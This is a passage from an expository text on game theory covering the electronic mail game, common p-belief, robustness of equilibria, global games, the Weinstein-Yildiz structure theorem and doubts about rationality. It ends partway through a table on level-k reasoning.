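The restriction to finitely many actions matters too. In another of Morris and Shin's examples, the two generals meet in one general's town, on a street with a bar at one end (point 0) and a restaurant at the other (point 1). Both prefer the bar in dry weather and the restaurant in wet weather, and dry and wet days are equally likely. The host sees the weather, while the visitor relies on a forecast that is wrong with probability ε. Each loses the square of the distance between them, so each does best to stand at the other's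 average position.

With ε at 0.01, the weather is always common 0.99-belief. Suppose the visitor goes to 0 when the forecast is dry and to 1 when it is wet. On a dry day, the host expects to find him at 0.01 on average and stands there. On a wet day, the host stands at 0.99. The host's two positions are now 0.98 apart, and when the visitor adjusts in the same way, his two positions are 0.9604 apart. The adjustments end only when both men go to the same spot whatever the weather. Without forecasting errors, they could have met at the bar in one kind of weather and at the restaurant in the other, so the prediction changes discontinuously even when closeness to common knowledge is measured by common p-belief.

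It is milder than Rubinstein's, though. The host's first adjustment gains him only ε², or 0.0001. If the generals ignored gains that small, their convention would survive. It would also survive if they could stand at only 101 evenly spaced spots and ε was below 0.005, because 0 is the nearest permitted spot to any point below 0.005. Ignoring small gains does not help in the electronic mail game, because a player who kept to B at the point where the other switches to A would lose more than 0.5.

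### Measuring the distance between beliefs

Mathematicians can define closeness between sets of beliefs in several ways, each called a topology. The product topology compares beliefs one level at a time. For any level, say the tenth, players who have exchanged enough messages have exactly the same beliefs about the game up to that level as players with common knowledge of GB. Long e-mail exchanges therefore converge to common knowledge in this topology.

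Under a uniform topology, beliefs are close to common knowledge only if they stay within a single margin of error at every level. However many messages have arrived, the players' beliefs still differ greatly from common knowledge at some higher level, so they do not converge to it as the number of messages grows. Common p-belief with p near 1 is close to common knowledge in this uniform sense.

One can also define closeness by behaviour. Dekel, Fudenberg and Morris (2006), as described in *Value-Based Distance Between Information Structures* (Gensbittel, Pęski and Renault, 2021), treat two types as close if, in any game, nearly the same actions are nearly rationalizable for both. They mostly let the margin vary from game to game, but a stricter version requires one margin for all games. Kajii and Morris (1998), in *Payoff continuity in incomplete information games*, use equilibrium payoffs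 instead. They ask whether every equilibrium under one set of beliefs has an approximate equilibrium under the other that gives every player about the same payoff.

Whether predictions stay stable depends heavily on which games are considered. Gensbittel and colleagues consider only zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss, and measure distance by how much the value of such a game can change. By this measure, the information in the electronic mail game does converge to common knowledge. Suppose payoffs lie between −1 and 1, and each player uses the strategy that would be best if the game were known. In a zero-sum game, that strategy guarantees the player at least the game's value whatever the opponent does, so neither player needs to consider the other's beliefs. Row always knows the game. Column picks the wrong strategy only if the first message fails, which happens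 with probability ε/2 and changes the payoff by at most 2. The value therefore differs from its common-knowledge level by at most ε.

| What has to be close | Do long, reliable e-mail exchanges come close to common knowledge? |
|---|---|
| Beliefs at each level taken separately | Yes |
| Beliefs at all levels at once | No |
| Nearly rationalizable actions in every game | No |
| The value of every zero-sum game | Yes |

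Morris compares common p-belief with a similar-sounding condition, iterated p-belief, in which player 1 p-believes the fact, p-believes that player 2 p-believes it, and so on, with each belief assessed separately. The two are equivalent when p is 1 but differ for lower p, because a player can give 90 per cent probability to each of two facts and less than 90 per cent to both being true. Morris constructs a fact that is iterated 0.999-belief almost all the time but never common 0.501-belief. His construction has about 5 × 10¹³²¹³ states, although he proves only that at least nine are necessary. In any model with a fixed number of states, iterated belief close enough to certainty does produce common p-belief.

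Other predictions hold under weaker conditions. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two people with the same prior cannot have common knowledge that they assign different probabilities to an event. Morris shows that an approximate version holds under *weak* common p-belief, which lets players disregard some of their information. If two people's probabilities are weak common 0.99-belief, the probabilities differ by at most 0.02. The e-mail exchange can satisfy this condition, since players who disregard the messages return to their prior. Pawlowitsch, Schrott and Toneian (2026) prove similar bounds for a wider class of probability models, including noisy conversations, in *Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge and Quantitative Agreement Theorems*.

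### Upper and lower hemicontinuity

A solution concept is lower hemicontinuous if every outcome in the exact prediction P(0) is a limit of outcomes in the nearby predictions P(ε) as ε goes to 0. This fails in the electronic mail game, where coordination on B is in P(0) but is not such a limit. A solution concept is upper hemicontinuous if every limit of outcomes in P(ε) belongs to P(0).

Every equilibrium has a counterpart in nearby games if "nearby" means that the payoffs are common p-belief with high probability, with p close to 1. When players randomise, this result requires counting an action as acceptable if its payoff is within a small margin of the best, because a randomising player is indifferent and the slightest change in beliefs can make her prefer one action. Kajii and Morris (1995), in *The Robustness of Equilibria to Incomplete Information*, interpret earlier results as showing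 that this definition of "nearby" is necessary as well as sufficient for lower hemicontinuity, the property that every equilibrium has such a counterpart.

### A small prior probability of different payoffs

A forecaster rarely knows what players believe about each other's beliefs, and may know only that the payoffs are very probably the ones in her model. The test in the published version of that paper, Kajii and Morris (1997), assumes only this weaker knowledge. Let η be the prior probability that some player's payoffs differ from the model or that some player is unsure of their own payoffs. An equilibrium is robust if every such game with a small enough η, whatever its information structure, has an equilibrium that produces nearly the same behaviour.

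Kajii and Morris's main sufficient condition for robustness uses p-dominance. A combination of actions is p-dominant if each player's action is a best reply whenever that player assigns probability at least p to the others playing theirs. In GB, a player prefers A if the other plays A with probability at least 1/3, so both playing A is 1/3-dominant. Both playing B is 2/3-dominant. They prove that an equilibrium is robust if the players' thresholds sum to less than 1. The sum is 2/3 for A, which is therefore robust, and 4/3 for B, which fails the condition. The e-mail system with a 0.99 prior on GB proves that B is fragile, which we could not conclude just from B failing a sufficient condition.

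The sum matters because of a link between prior probability and common p-belief. With two players and a common prior, suppose that the expected payoffs, known to each player, have probability 1 − η. For any p below 1/2, these payoffs are common p-belief with probability at least

1 − η(1 − p)/(1 − 2p).

| p | Lower bound when η = 0.01 |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 98.9% |
| 1/3 | 98% |
| 0.4 | 97% |
| 0.45 | 94.5% |
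| 0.49 | 74.5% |
| 0.5 or more | none |

So if GB describes the payoffs with probability 0.99, there is an equilibrium in which both players choose A at least 98 per cent of the time, however information reaches them. No such guarantee is possible for B when its confidence threshold is 2/3. If both players lose 2 when only one chooses B, as in the earlier variant, the threshold falls to 2/5 and B becomes the robust action.

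In nearly all games with two players and two actions, exactly one equilibrium is robust. If the game has two equilibria without randomisation, the risk-dominant one is robust. The condition is much harder to meet in larger groups. With ten players and equal thresholds, each player must be willing to act even when they think there is a less than 10 per cent chance that all the others will.

Some games have no robust equilibrium, even when they have only one equilibrium and it is strict. Kajii and Morris give an example with three players in a circle. Each can play safe and get 1/4, or choose heads or tails. A player who chooses heads or tails gets 1 for mismatching the previous player, −1 for matching, and 0 if the previous player played safe. Three players in a circle cannot all mismatch, and the only equilibrium is for everyone to play safe. But if one type of player 1 always chooses heads,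 a player 2 who thinks she is likely enough to face this type chooses tails, a player 3 who expects that chooses heads, and so on round the circle. With suitable beliefs, nobody ever plays safe, however unlikely the type that always chooses heads is.

This test is demanding because an equilibrium must survive every possible information structure. Kajii and Morris note that all strict equilibria would pass if the test included only altered games with a bounded number of states, or only games in which the players' signals about payoffs were independent. A forecaster who has reason to assume either restriction can keep B on her list.

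### When the forecaster's model already includes uncertainty

*Incomplete Information Robustness* (Morris and Ui, 2026) extends the test to models in which the players are already unsure of the payoffs. In its opening example, two players choose between α and β, and two states are equally likely. Each player gets 1 if their actions match in the first state or differ in the second, and 0 otherwise. Neither knows the state, so each expects 1/2 whatever the two choose.

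Morris and Ui then add a rare third state in which player 1 must choose α and player 2 wants to choose differently. A number n is 0 in this state, odd in the first state and even in the second. As in the electronic mail game, each player can only narrow n down to two neighbouring values, except that player 1 knows when n is 0.

| n | Player 1 | Player 2 | What pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | α | β | α for player 1, a mismatch for player 2 |
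| 1 | β | β | the same action |
| 2 | β | α | different actions |
| 3 | α | α | the same action |
| 4 | α | β | different actions |

The pattern repeats from there, and it is the only equilibrium. As the third state becomes negligible, each player still thinks the two main states almost equally likely, yet the pair choose correctly every time and their expected payoff is 1 instead of 1/2. No equilibrium of the original model has this outcome. A mediator who knew the state could reproduce it by privately recommending actions so that neither player learnt anything about the state from their own recommendation. Morris and Ui therefore add such outcomes, which they call belief-invariant Bayes correlated equilibria, to the list of possible predictions.

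Their main theorem concerns games with a potential, a single function that changes by the same amount as a player's own payoff whenever that player switches action. They also treat a generalised version. The set of mediated outcomes with the highest expected potential is robust. The simpler case of known payoffs gives another way to see the result for GB. If the potential is 0 when both play A, it falls to −2 when one player switches to B and rises to −1 when the other follows. Both playing A therefore has a higher potential than both playing B, although B gives both players higher payoffs.

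### Knowledge at different times

Delays can prevent common knowledge even if every message arrives. Suppose a message takes one or two seconds to arrive and the receiver does not know when it was sent. After two seconds, the sender knows that it has arrived. The receiver must wait one second after getting it to be sure that she knows, because it may have taken only one second to reach him. Each further level of knowledge about what the other knows takes longer, so the message never becomes common knowledge. Gonczarowski and Moses (2024), in *Common Knowledge, Regained*, observe that by this reasoning nothing new that people say in a video call becomes common knowledge, because the connection lags unpredictably.

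They propose a definition that refers to events instead of clock times. When the sender sends the message, she knows that the receiver will know, when he receives it, that she knew its contents, and so on. Under this definition, the contents of a note become common knowledge even if a carrier pigeon takes anywhere from seven to eight hours to deliver it, as long as pigeons always arrive.

Analysts can use this definition to predict behaviour that they would miss with the ordinary one. Suppose two generals want to attack at sundown and must start preparing at least an hour before. One learns around noon that conditions are good and sends a messenger, who is certain to arrive in one to two hours. In the ordinary sense, the news is not common knowledge before sundown. Yet there is an equilibrium in which the first general prepares on sending the message and the second on receiving it. For a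 large family of such games with unlimited penalties for error, Gonczarowski and Moses show that an equilibrium with an attack exists if and only if the generals can attain common knowledge, as newly defined, in time. With finite penalties, common p-belief, relaxed in the same way, replaces common knowledge.

The new definition does not restore coordination in the electronic mail game, where messages may never arrive, or when the generals care about who starts first. In a timing game that Morris and Shin describe, a message is equally likely to arrive at once or after a short delay, and the generals have no synchronised clocks. Suppose the delay is one second, and a general gains 1 for each second of joint attack and loses 2 for each second of attacking alone. If the second general plans to attack y seconds after receiving the message, then y seconds after the first general sends it, the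 second is equally likely to have started or to need another second. Attacking during that second brings the first general −1/2 on average, so he waits until y + 1. The second general also waits until he is sure that the first has started, so y must equal the first general's waiting time, y + 1. This is impossible, so neither general ever attacks.

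## How one remote possibility settles behaviour everywhere

After many messages in the electronic mail game, both players know to a high order that the game is GB. They still choose A because of what Row would do in GA. This is a contagion argument, in which one type's forced action forces the next type's action, and so on through all the types. Contagion arguments apply to many other games and do not always lead to the safe action.

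### What a contagion argument needs

A contagion argument starts from a type with a dominant action, one that is best whatever the other player does. In the electronic mail game, this type is Row when the game is GA. Some type of the other player must then think it likely enough that she is facing this type, as Column does when she has received no message. The payoffs must also reward matching, so that a player who expects A wants to play A.

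An investment game shows what happens when one of these ingredients is missing. The payoffs depend on a number θ.

| | Other player invests | Other player does not invest |
|---|---|---|
| **Invest** | θ | θ − 1 |
| **Do not invest** | 0 | 0 |

Not investing is dominant if θ is below 0, and investing is dominant if θ is above 1. In between, each player wants to do whatever the other does.

Suppose it is common knowledge that θ lies between 0.2 and 0.8. Then no type has a dominant action, so the chain of reasoning has no starting point. Whatever else the players believe about θ or each other, there is one equilibrium in which both always invest and another in which neither ever does.

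Now suppose θ can only be −0.5, 0.4 or 1.3, and each player observes it with an error of at most 0.1. Not investing is dominant when θ is −0.5, but a player who observes something near 0.4 knows that θ is not −0.5 and that the other player knows this too. No chain of beliefs about what the other player might have observed leads from 0.4 to −0.5, so both equilibria remain when θ is 0.4.

Suppose the market has room for only one investor, so that a lone investor gets θ and two investors get θ − 1 each. A player who thinks θ is slightly above 0 may invest if she expects the other to stay out, or stay out if she expects the other to invest, so knowing that nobody invests below 0 doesn't settle what she should do. *Global Games with Strategic Substitutes* shows that, for a class of such games in which the players' payoffs differ, small private noise still selects one equilibrium, in which the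 players start investing at different cutoffs.

### A global game

Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme introduced global games in 1993. In these games, players observe the payoffs with small private errors, and the possible payoffs vary widely enough that each action is dominant for some of them. Heifetz and Kets (2018) use the investment game as their example in *Robust multiplicity with a grain of naiveté*. In their version, θ is uniformly distributed between −1 and 2, and each player sees θ plus an independent error drawn uniformly from −ε to ε.

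If ε is 0, both actions are rationalizable whenever θ is between 0 and 1. Now let ε be positive but small. A player with signal x expects θ to be x on average, so if she thinks the other player will stay out with probability q, her expected payoff from investing is x − q.

Nobody invests with a signal below 0. Now suppose nobody invests with a signal below some number k. A player whose signal is exactly k thinks the other player's signal is equally likely to be lower or higher than hers. The probability q that the other player does not invest is therefore at least 1/2, and her expected payoff from investing is at most k − 1/2. If k is below 1/2, this payoff is negative, and it is still negative for signals slightly above k. Players with those signals do not invest either, so the boundary moves up.

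To find how far it moves, consider a player whose signal is d above k, where d is at most 2ε. She gives probability

(1/2)(1 − d/2ε)²

to the other's signal being below k. The new boundary is the signal that equals this probability. The same argument runs downwards from 1, above which everyone invests. With ε = 0.1, the two boundaries move as follows.

| Rounds of reasoning | Nobody invests below | Everybody invests above |
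|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.107 | 0.893 |
| 2 | 0.186 | 0.814 |
| 5 | 0.330 | 0.670 |
| 10 | 0.435 | 0.565 |
| no limit | 0.5 | 0.5 |

With less noise, each step is shorter, but the boundaries still meet at 1/2. The cutoff is exactly 1/2 here for any small ε because all values of θ are equally likely. If θ has another smooth distribution, the cutoff approaches 1/2 as ε shrinks, because the distribution is almost flat over such a narrow range.

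Investing is the risk-dominant action when θ is above 1/2, because its expected payoff against an opponent who is equally likely to do either is θ − 1/2. The global game therefore selects the risk-dominant action everywhere, which can leave both players worse off than if they had both invested. Suppose ε is 0.001 and both players see 0.4. Neither invests, even though they have mutual knowledge of order 200 that θ is positive and each would get about 0.4 if both invested.

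Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin applied this method to currency attacks in 1998. In the version set out in lecture slides from MIT, each of many speculators decides whether to attack a pegged currency at a cost t. The government gives up the peg if the share who attack reaches a(θ), which is higher when the economy is stronger. A successful attacker earns the gap between the pegged rate e* and the floating rate f(θ). A speculator at the cutoff doesn't know whether most others saw better or worse news than he did, so for him every share of attackers from 0 to 1 is equally likely. As the noise vanishes, the cutoff θ* solves

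(1 − a(θ*))(e* − f(θ*)) = t.

For example, let a(θ) equal θ and let a successful attack always earn 1. If the cost of attacking is 0.2, the peg falls whenever θ is below 0.8. Raising the cost to 0.5 lowers the cutoff to 0.5. If θ were common knowledge, a successful attack and no attack would both be equilibria for every θ between 0 and 1 at either cost, so one could not use the model to predict whether a tax on speculation would help.

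### Other noise selects the other action

The global game selects the risk-dominant action because of the particular noise in it. In 2007, Weinstein and Yildiz, in *A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability with Application to Robust Predictions of Refinements*, illustrated this with an example based on Morris and Shin's work. Both players see a public estimate y of θ as well as their private signals. The errors are normally distributed, and the private signals become far more accurate than the public one as the noise shrinks. With the variances that Weinstein and Yildiz choose, the cutoff c in the limit solves

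c = Φ(√π (c − y)),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. The cutoff is about 0.95 if y is 0 and about 0.05 if y is 1. So if θ is 0.4, neither player invests in the first case and both invest in the second, although their private signals leave them almost no doubt about θ in either.

The public estimate, y, matters because it helps a player guess what the other player has seen. If y is 1, a player who sees a signal of 0.4 is practically sure that θ is close to 0.4, but suspects that her signal is slightly too low. She thinks there is an 86 per cent chance that the other player's signal is higher than hers.

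Weinstein and Yildiz also run the electronic mail game in reverse. The messages report a game in which θ is 0.4, and investing is dominant in the alternative game. Investing at 0.4 requires 60 per cent confidence that the other player will invest. In their version, half of all messages fail, so a player whose message goes unanswered thinks there is a two-thirds chance that it never arrived. That is enough for investing to spread to every type. With a failure rate below one third, investing would not spread this way. If not investing is dominant in the alternative game instead, nobody ever invests. So even when two players know to order 1,000 that θ is 0.4, a possibility that both have ruled out still determines what they do.

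### The structure theorem

Weinstein and Yildiz consider finite games in which each action is strictly dominant for some possible payoffs. They prove that if an action is rationalizable for a type from a model with finitely many types, then there are types arbitrarily close to that type for which it is the only rationalizable action. Two types are close if they have nearly the same beliefs at each level up to some high order. Further small changes in the nearby types' beliefs do not alter the prediction.

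Ann and Bob's game illustrates the proof. Ann's rationalizable actions are x and y, and Bob's are l and c. One chain of beliefs starts with a Bob who believes that the payoffs make c dominant. An Ann who is certain of the true payoffs, but certain that she faces this Bob, can only play y. A Bob who is certain of the true payoffs and certain that he faces this Ann can only play c. After a hundred steps, a player is certain of the true payoffs, certain that the other is certain of them, and so on for a hundred levels, but still has just one rationalizable action. A second chain, starting with a Bob who believes that l is dominant, leads to x and l instead. If an Ann from the second chain meets a Bob from the first, they play (x, c), which is not an equilibrium.

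The general proof works the same way. If an action is the best reply to a mixture of opponents' actions, Weinstein and Yildiz replace each action in the mixture with a type that is forced to take it, and they leave the probabilities unchanged.

Every type with several rationalizable actions therefore lies on a border between regions where different actions are forced, like a player in the global game whose signal is exactly 1/2. Types with one rationalizable action are dense, meaning that every type has some of them arbitrarily close to it. Weinstein and Yildiz warn that this density does not make types with several rationalizable actions improbable.

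The theorem poses a problem for refinements, the rules game theorists use to choose among rationalizable outcomes. Suppose a forecaster predicts investment at θ = 0.4 because it gives both players higher payoffs. In the global game with small noise, not investing is the only rationalizable action, so her rule must select it there. A rule that selects the risk-dominant action has the same problem in the example with a high public estimate. A refinement's prediction is robust in this sense only if it holds for every rationalizable action, and in that case the refinement isn't needed.

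How damaging this is depends on what the forecaster can know. Weinstein and Yildiz consider an observer who can measure beliefs only up to some finite order and knows nothing about how the players came to hold them. Kajii and Morris's test, by contrast, requires the payoffs in the model to have a high prior probability. The reversed e-mail game fails this test because its alternative game has a prior probability of one half. The structure theorem is therefore consistent with Kajii and Morris's finding that risk-dominant equilibria are robust.

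### Infinitely repeated games

In an infinitely repeated game, players usually discount the future, so a payoff one round later counts only δ times as much, with δ below 1. According to the folk theorem, sufficiently patient players can sustain almost any average payoffs in equilibrium, provided the payoffs are feasible and each player gets more than the others could hold them to. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 1, 4 and 0, such players could average 2.9 each or 1.1 each.

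Weinstein and Yildiz (2013), in *Robust Predictions in Infinite-Horizon Games*, show that no robust refinement can narrow this range. For each payoff combination in the interior of the range, some types close to common knowledge of the game have a single rationalizable plan and expect approximately those payoffs. This remains true if δ and the repeated structure stay common knowledge and the players doubt only the stage-game payoffs, although the plan is then unique only up to a date that can be arbitrarily distant.

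Weinstein and Yildiz illustrate the method with a prisoner's dilemma played twice. One player is almost certain that the payoffs are the usual ones and that her opponent always defects. She gives a small probability to different payoffs, under which cooperation is dominant and her opponent always cooperates. She defects in the first round. If her opponent cooperates in that round, she concludes that the payoffs are the unusual ones and cooperates in the second. Her only rationalizable plan is therefore to defect first and then copy her opponent's first move.

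A second player is almost certain that he faces someone like her, but he shares her small doubt about the payoffs. He cooperates first, because cooperating and then defecting brings him 0 + 4, while defecting twice brings 1 + 1. If she unexpectedly cooperates, he too changes his mind about the payoffs and cooperates again. His only rationalizable plan is tit-for-tat, though he isn't committed to it.

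If two players like him meet in an ordinary two-round prisoner's dilemma, they cooperate in both rounds, which surprises them both. Types can expect the outcome they produce only if that outcome is an equilibrium, so the result about average payoffs starts from equilibrium plans.

### Limiting the possible doubts

The richness assumption may allow far-fetched doubts. In an auction, it requires an absurd bid to be dominant for some possible payoffs, so the bidders cannot have common knowledge of the rules. Penta (2013) drops the assumption in *On the structure of rationalizability for arbitrary spaces of uncertainty*. He starts with the actions that are dominant for some possible payoffs, then repeatedly adds every action that is the unique best reply to some belief about the payoffs and the actions already included. If beliefs confined to the final set can justify a rationalizable action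 in that set, then that action is the only rationalizable one for some nearby type.

A small change in beliefs can settle behaviour even when only a few actions are ever dominant. In Penta's example, two people each propose an amount of a public good, from 0 to 1 in steps of a quarter, and the authority provides the average. Both want the amount to equal θ. Only the proposals 0 and 1 are ever dominant. But a person who thinks θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1/4, and expects the other to propose 0, does best to propose 1/4. Similar beliefs justify proposing 1/2 or 3/4. If both know that θ is 1/2, one would expect each to propose 1/2, yet for each of the five proposals there is a nearby type who must make it. The rules and the preferences remain common knowledge throughout.

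In other games, the restriction allows a robust prediction. Suppose it is common knowledge that θ never exceeds 0.9 in the investment game. Investing is then never dominant, and it is never the best reply to someone who stays out, so Penta's procedure does not reach it. Since no type has to invest, the prediction that nobody invests is robust to small errors about beliefs, even at θ = 0.8, where investing is risk-dominant.

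*Robust Predictions in Dynamic Games with Incomplete Information* (Wang, 2026) gives a necessary and sufficient condition for small changes in beliefs to be able to single out every rationalizable strategy in games where players move in turn. The condition is that each strategy that is rationalizable for some type is the only rationalizable strategy for some type with the same information about payoffs. Wang's first example shows how much predictions depend on which doubts are allowed. Player 1 can take an outside option that gives both players 2, or enter and go left or right. If she enters, player 2 goes left or right without seeing which way she went. They get 3 each if they match. If they do not, player 2 gets 0, and player 1 gets ω if she went left and −ω if she went right. Player 1 knows ω, and everyone initially believes that it is 0.

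| Values of ω that remain possible | Strongest robust prediction |
|---|---|
| only 0 | any selection counts as robust, because there is no doubt to test it |
| 0 and 4 | player 1 enters, and both go left |
| 0, 4 and −4 | nothing beyond rationalizability |

If ω is 4, entering and going left is dominant, and this choice spreads by contagion. If ω can also be −4, a second chain of contagion leads to going right. A player 1 who thinks both chains are equally likely expects only 1.5 from entering, so she takes the outside option.

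Wang also applies this to a well-known signalling game. A sender, who is either strong or weak, chooses beer or quiche for breakfast while a receiver watches. Strong senders prefer beer and weak ones quiche, but both care more about avoiding a fight, and the receiver wants to fight only the weak. When it is common knowledge that the receiver cannot see the sender's strength, as is normally assumed, ordinary rationalizability allows either kind of sender to choose either breakfast. Wang lets the players doubt that the sender's strength is private. If weak senders are the minority, the strongest robust prediction is then that both kinds choose beer and the receiver fights only someone who chooses quiche.

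Another of Wang's applications concerns doubt about whether one player will see the other's move before acting. Suppose we predict that each player chooses either the action they would take if they moved first and the other saw it, or the best reply to the action the other would take in that position. This prediction is always robust. When the payoffs of GB are common knowledge, both of these actions are B, since a player who saw B would reply with B. Doubt about who can see what therefore supports B, unlike the doubt about payoffs that led the players of the electronic mail game to A.

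### Players who stop reasoning

All these chains assume that players can reason to any depth and commonly believe this of each other. In the global game with ε = 0.001, each round moves the boundary by less than 0.002, so it takes more than 200 rounds to rule out investing at a signal of 0.4. Heifetz and Kets relax the assumption. In their model, a player of depth 1 has beliefs about θ but none about the other player's beliefs, and thinks the other might take either action. With a signal of 0.4, she may therefore invest or not. A player of depth 2 who has a similar signal and believes he faces her can also justify either action, and the same argument extends to greater depths.

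Multiplicity now spreads by contagion, as a forced action did before. It reaches even players who can reason to unlimited depth, believe that the other player can too, and so on to any finite order. Heifetz and Kets show that once the noise is small enough, both actions remain rationalizable for such players at any signal between 0 and 1, and that further small changes in beliefs do not rule out either action. The risk-dominant action is therefore no longer the only prediction. *Robust multiplicity with (transfinitely) vanishing naiveté* (2019) extends the result to cases where limited reasoning is only an "extremely remote rumor".

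The structure theorem still holds, because it covers only players who commonly believe in unlimited reasoning. If players may also have slight doubts about that, some types close to the standard model have one forced action, while others have several actions that robustly remain.

### What a modeller may still predict

A modeller who knows only the players' beliefs up to some finite order can still rely on any prediction that holds for all rationalizable actions. In the investment game, players stay out if θ is clearly below 0 and invest if it is clearly above 1. Another such prediction is that Ann does not play z. These predictions need no refinement, and small errors about beliefs at any level do not change them.

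The modeller needs evidence about how the players learn θ to predict what happens when θ is between 0 and 1. The cutoff of 1/2 and the predicted effect of a change in costs are reasonable forecasts if the players rely on separate private reports, but not if they have all just heard the same announcement.

Knowing the source of the doubt can also help in repeated games. Weinstein and Yildiz describe a 2011 result by Chassang and Takahashi for doubts that are unlikely and independent from round to round. Roughly, an equilibrium is robust if the action it prescribes in each round is risk-dominant once the value of future play is included. In the infinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs above, each player could cooperate until someone defects, then defect for ever. This is an equilibrium if δ is at least 1/3, but cooperation is risk-dominant only if δ is above 1/2.

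Heifetz and Kets identify models in which players may have limited depth of reasoning and every strict equilibrium is robust. Robustness then gives no reason to prefer one equilibrium over another, but a modeller can choose among them on other grounds, such as higher payoffs or evidence about how people learn to play. That choice doesn't depend on beliefs that nobody can measure.

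## Doubt about rationality can restore coordination

Each step of the induction in the electronic mail game uses one more layer of certainty that the players are rational. Lederman keeps the payoffs and messages the same but removes some of those layers.

Lederman first supposes that the two generals have never met, and that each suspects the other may be a fanatic who will attack no matter how many of his soldiers die. Each also suspects that the other suspects this of him, and so on. Notes that read "I will attack only if I believe that you will" remove the first few levels of suspicion but never all of them. Lederman proves that the generals can both be rational and attack without commonly believing that they will, however many orders of mutual belief in rationality they have.

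### Two types of each player

Lederman's model of the electronic mail game has two types of Row, R1 and R2, and two types of Column, C1 and C2. The failure rate ε is 0.1, and the number of messages that arrive does not depend on a player's type.

| Type | Belief about the other player | Plays B after sending |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | certainly C1 | at least 1 message |
| C1 | 0.6 R1, 0.4 R2 | at least 1 message |
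| R2 | 0.6 C1, 0.4 C2 | at least 2 messages |
| C2 | certainly R2 | at least 2 messages |

Only R1 is irrational. After one unanswered message, R1 plays B despite expecting a payoff of −11/19, the most Row could expect from B in the original induction.

This makes B a sensible choice for C1 after she has sent one message. Row has then sent one message with probability 10/19 and two with probability 9/19. R1 plays B in both cases and R2 only in the second, so C1 expects B with probability 0.6 + 0.4(9/19) = 15/19. Her expected payoff from B is

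(15/19)(1) + (4/19)(−2) = 7/19.

R2 is in the same position after two messages. C1 plays B after sending one message or two, while C2 plays B only after sending two, and R2 again expects 7/19. C2 is certain that she faces R2, so after sending two messages she knows that Row will play B.

When R2 meets C2, each is certain that the other is rational, but R2 thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that he faces C1, who is not certain that Row is rational. In GB, R2 and C2 both play B whenever the first three messages arrive, which happens 73 per cent of the time. With more types, the doubt about rationality can begin at any higher order.

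The model allows B but does not require it. If R2 always played A, C1 would expect B with probability only 0.6, which is less than the 2/3 she needs to play B, so she would play A too.

### How large the doubt has to be

The doubt in this model can be remote, but it is large where it occurs. C1 thinks Row is more likely to be irrational than not. If all four types' beliefs come from a common prior, R1's prior probability is 9/19, or nearly one half.

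A simpler kind of doubt shows how much of this is necessary. Suppose it is common knowledge that each player has a probability δ of always choosing B, independently of the messages and the other player. The calculation below uses the same payoffs and again sets ε to 0.1.

A rational Column who has received nothing still plays A, because the game is probably GA. After one unanswered message, Row therefore expects A with a probability of at least (1 − δ)(10/19). Even if Column plays B in every other case, B is worthwhile only if

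(1 − δ)(10/19) ≤ 1/3,

so δ must be at least 11/30, or about 37 per cent. If δ is lower, Row plays A, Column faces the same inequality at her next step, and the induction continues as before. When δ is 0.01, the most that Row can expect from B rises only from −0.579 to −0.563. Once δ reaches 11/30, there is an equilibrium in which rational players choose B after sending one message.

For other failure rates, the threshold is (1 + ε)/3, so better messages never bring it below one third. A smaller penalty does more. If playing B alone costs c instead of 2, and c is at least 1, the threshold is

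(c − 1 + ε)/(1 + c).

When c is 1.1 and ε is 0.01, a doubt of about 5 per cent is enough, but B is then already very nearly risk-dominant.

The calculation also shows when doubt leaves the prediction unchanged. For ε = 0.1, the induction still works and the players choose A if rationality is common p-belief with p above 19/30 and the players' information about rationality is independent of the messages.

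### Longer chains and rarer irrationality

Takamiya and Tanaka (2006), in *Mutual knowledge of rationality in the electronic mail game*, compare the players' mutual knowledge that the game is GB with their mutual knowledge that they are rational. They assume it is common knowledge that Row plays A in GA, and prove that rational players can both choose B only if they know the payoffs to a higher order than they know each other's rationality.

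For example, R2 and C2 have mutual knowledge of rationality of order 1. When each has sent one message, they also have mutual knowledge of order 1 that the game is GB, and they play A. When each has sent two, they have mutual knowledge of order 3 that the game is GB, and they play B. Rubinstein's result applies to the case in which rationality is common knowledge.

Meeting the condition does not guarantee coordination. In one of Takamiya and Tanaka's examples, there is a negligible chance that Column always plays B. Row is therefore never certain that Column is rational, so rationality is not even first-order mutual knowledge. One delivered message is then enough to meet the condition, yet Row and the rational Column always play A.

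In another construction, the condition is sufficient as well as necessary. Each player has a number, which is how many messages they must have sent before they play B. A Column whose number is 0 plays B even when she has received nothing, which is irrational. A Row whose number is 1 thinks Column's number is 0 or 1, a Column whose number is 1 thinks Row's is 1 or 2, and so on up to some maximum K. With the payoffs used here and ε at 0.1, each rational type must give the lower of the two numbers a probability of at least 11/30, as in the calculation for δ.

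Each pair of numbers in this chain can be up to 19/11 times as likely as the pair before it, so the pair that contains the irrational Column can be very unlikely if the chain is long. Takamiya and Tanaka's formula gives the following values.

| Most messages any type requires (K) | Highest order of mutual knowledge of rationality | Smallest possible prior probability of an irrational player |
|---|---|---|
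| 1 | 0 | 37% |
| 2 | 2 | 9.2% |
| 3 | 4 | 2.8% |
| 5 | 8 | 0.31% |
| 10 | 18 | 0.0013% |

So the probability of irrationality before the players learn their types can be as small as one likes, provided that one type still thinks irrationality at least 37 per cent likely. However, the players may then need more messages before they coordinate. If the penalty for playing B alone exceeds 2.8, lengthening the chain no longer makes the required prior probability of irrationality approach zero. With a penalty of 5, that probability is at least 54 per cent in any chain of this kind.

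### Players who reason only a few steps

Rubinstein suspected that people do not follow the induction because they do not reason by induction. Level-k models express this idea. A level-0 player acts on a fixed habit, while a player at a higher level k can take k steps of reasoning and believes the other player is at a lower level. Strzalecki (2014), in *Depth of Reasoning and Higher Order Beliefs*, analyses the electronic mail game for any beliefs players might have about those lower levels.

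Suppose level-0 players always choose B. A level-1 Column plays A if she has received nothing and otherwise plays B. A level-2 Row who has sent one message thinks Column may have received nothing. In that case, a level-0 Column would play B and a level-1 Column would play A, so Row's choice depends on how likely he thinks each level is.

The next table shows how many messages a player must have sent before choosing B when ε = 0.1. In the first version, each player thinks the other is exactly one level below them. In the second, each player thinks the other's level follows a Poisson distribution with mean 1.5, truncated to levels below their own.

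| Player's level | Row, one level below | Column, one level below | Row, Poisson | Column, Poisson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
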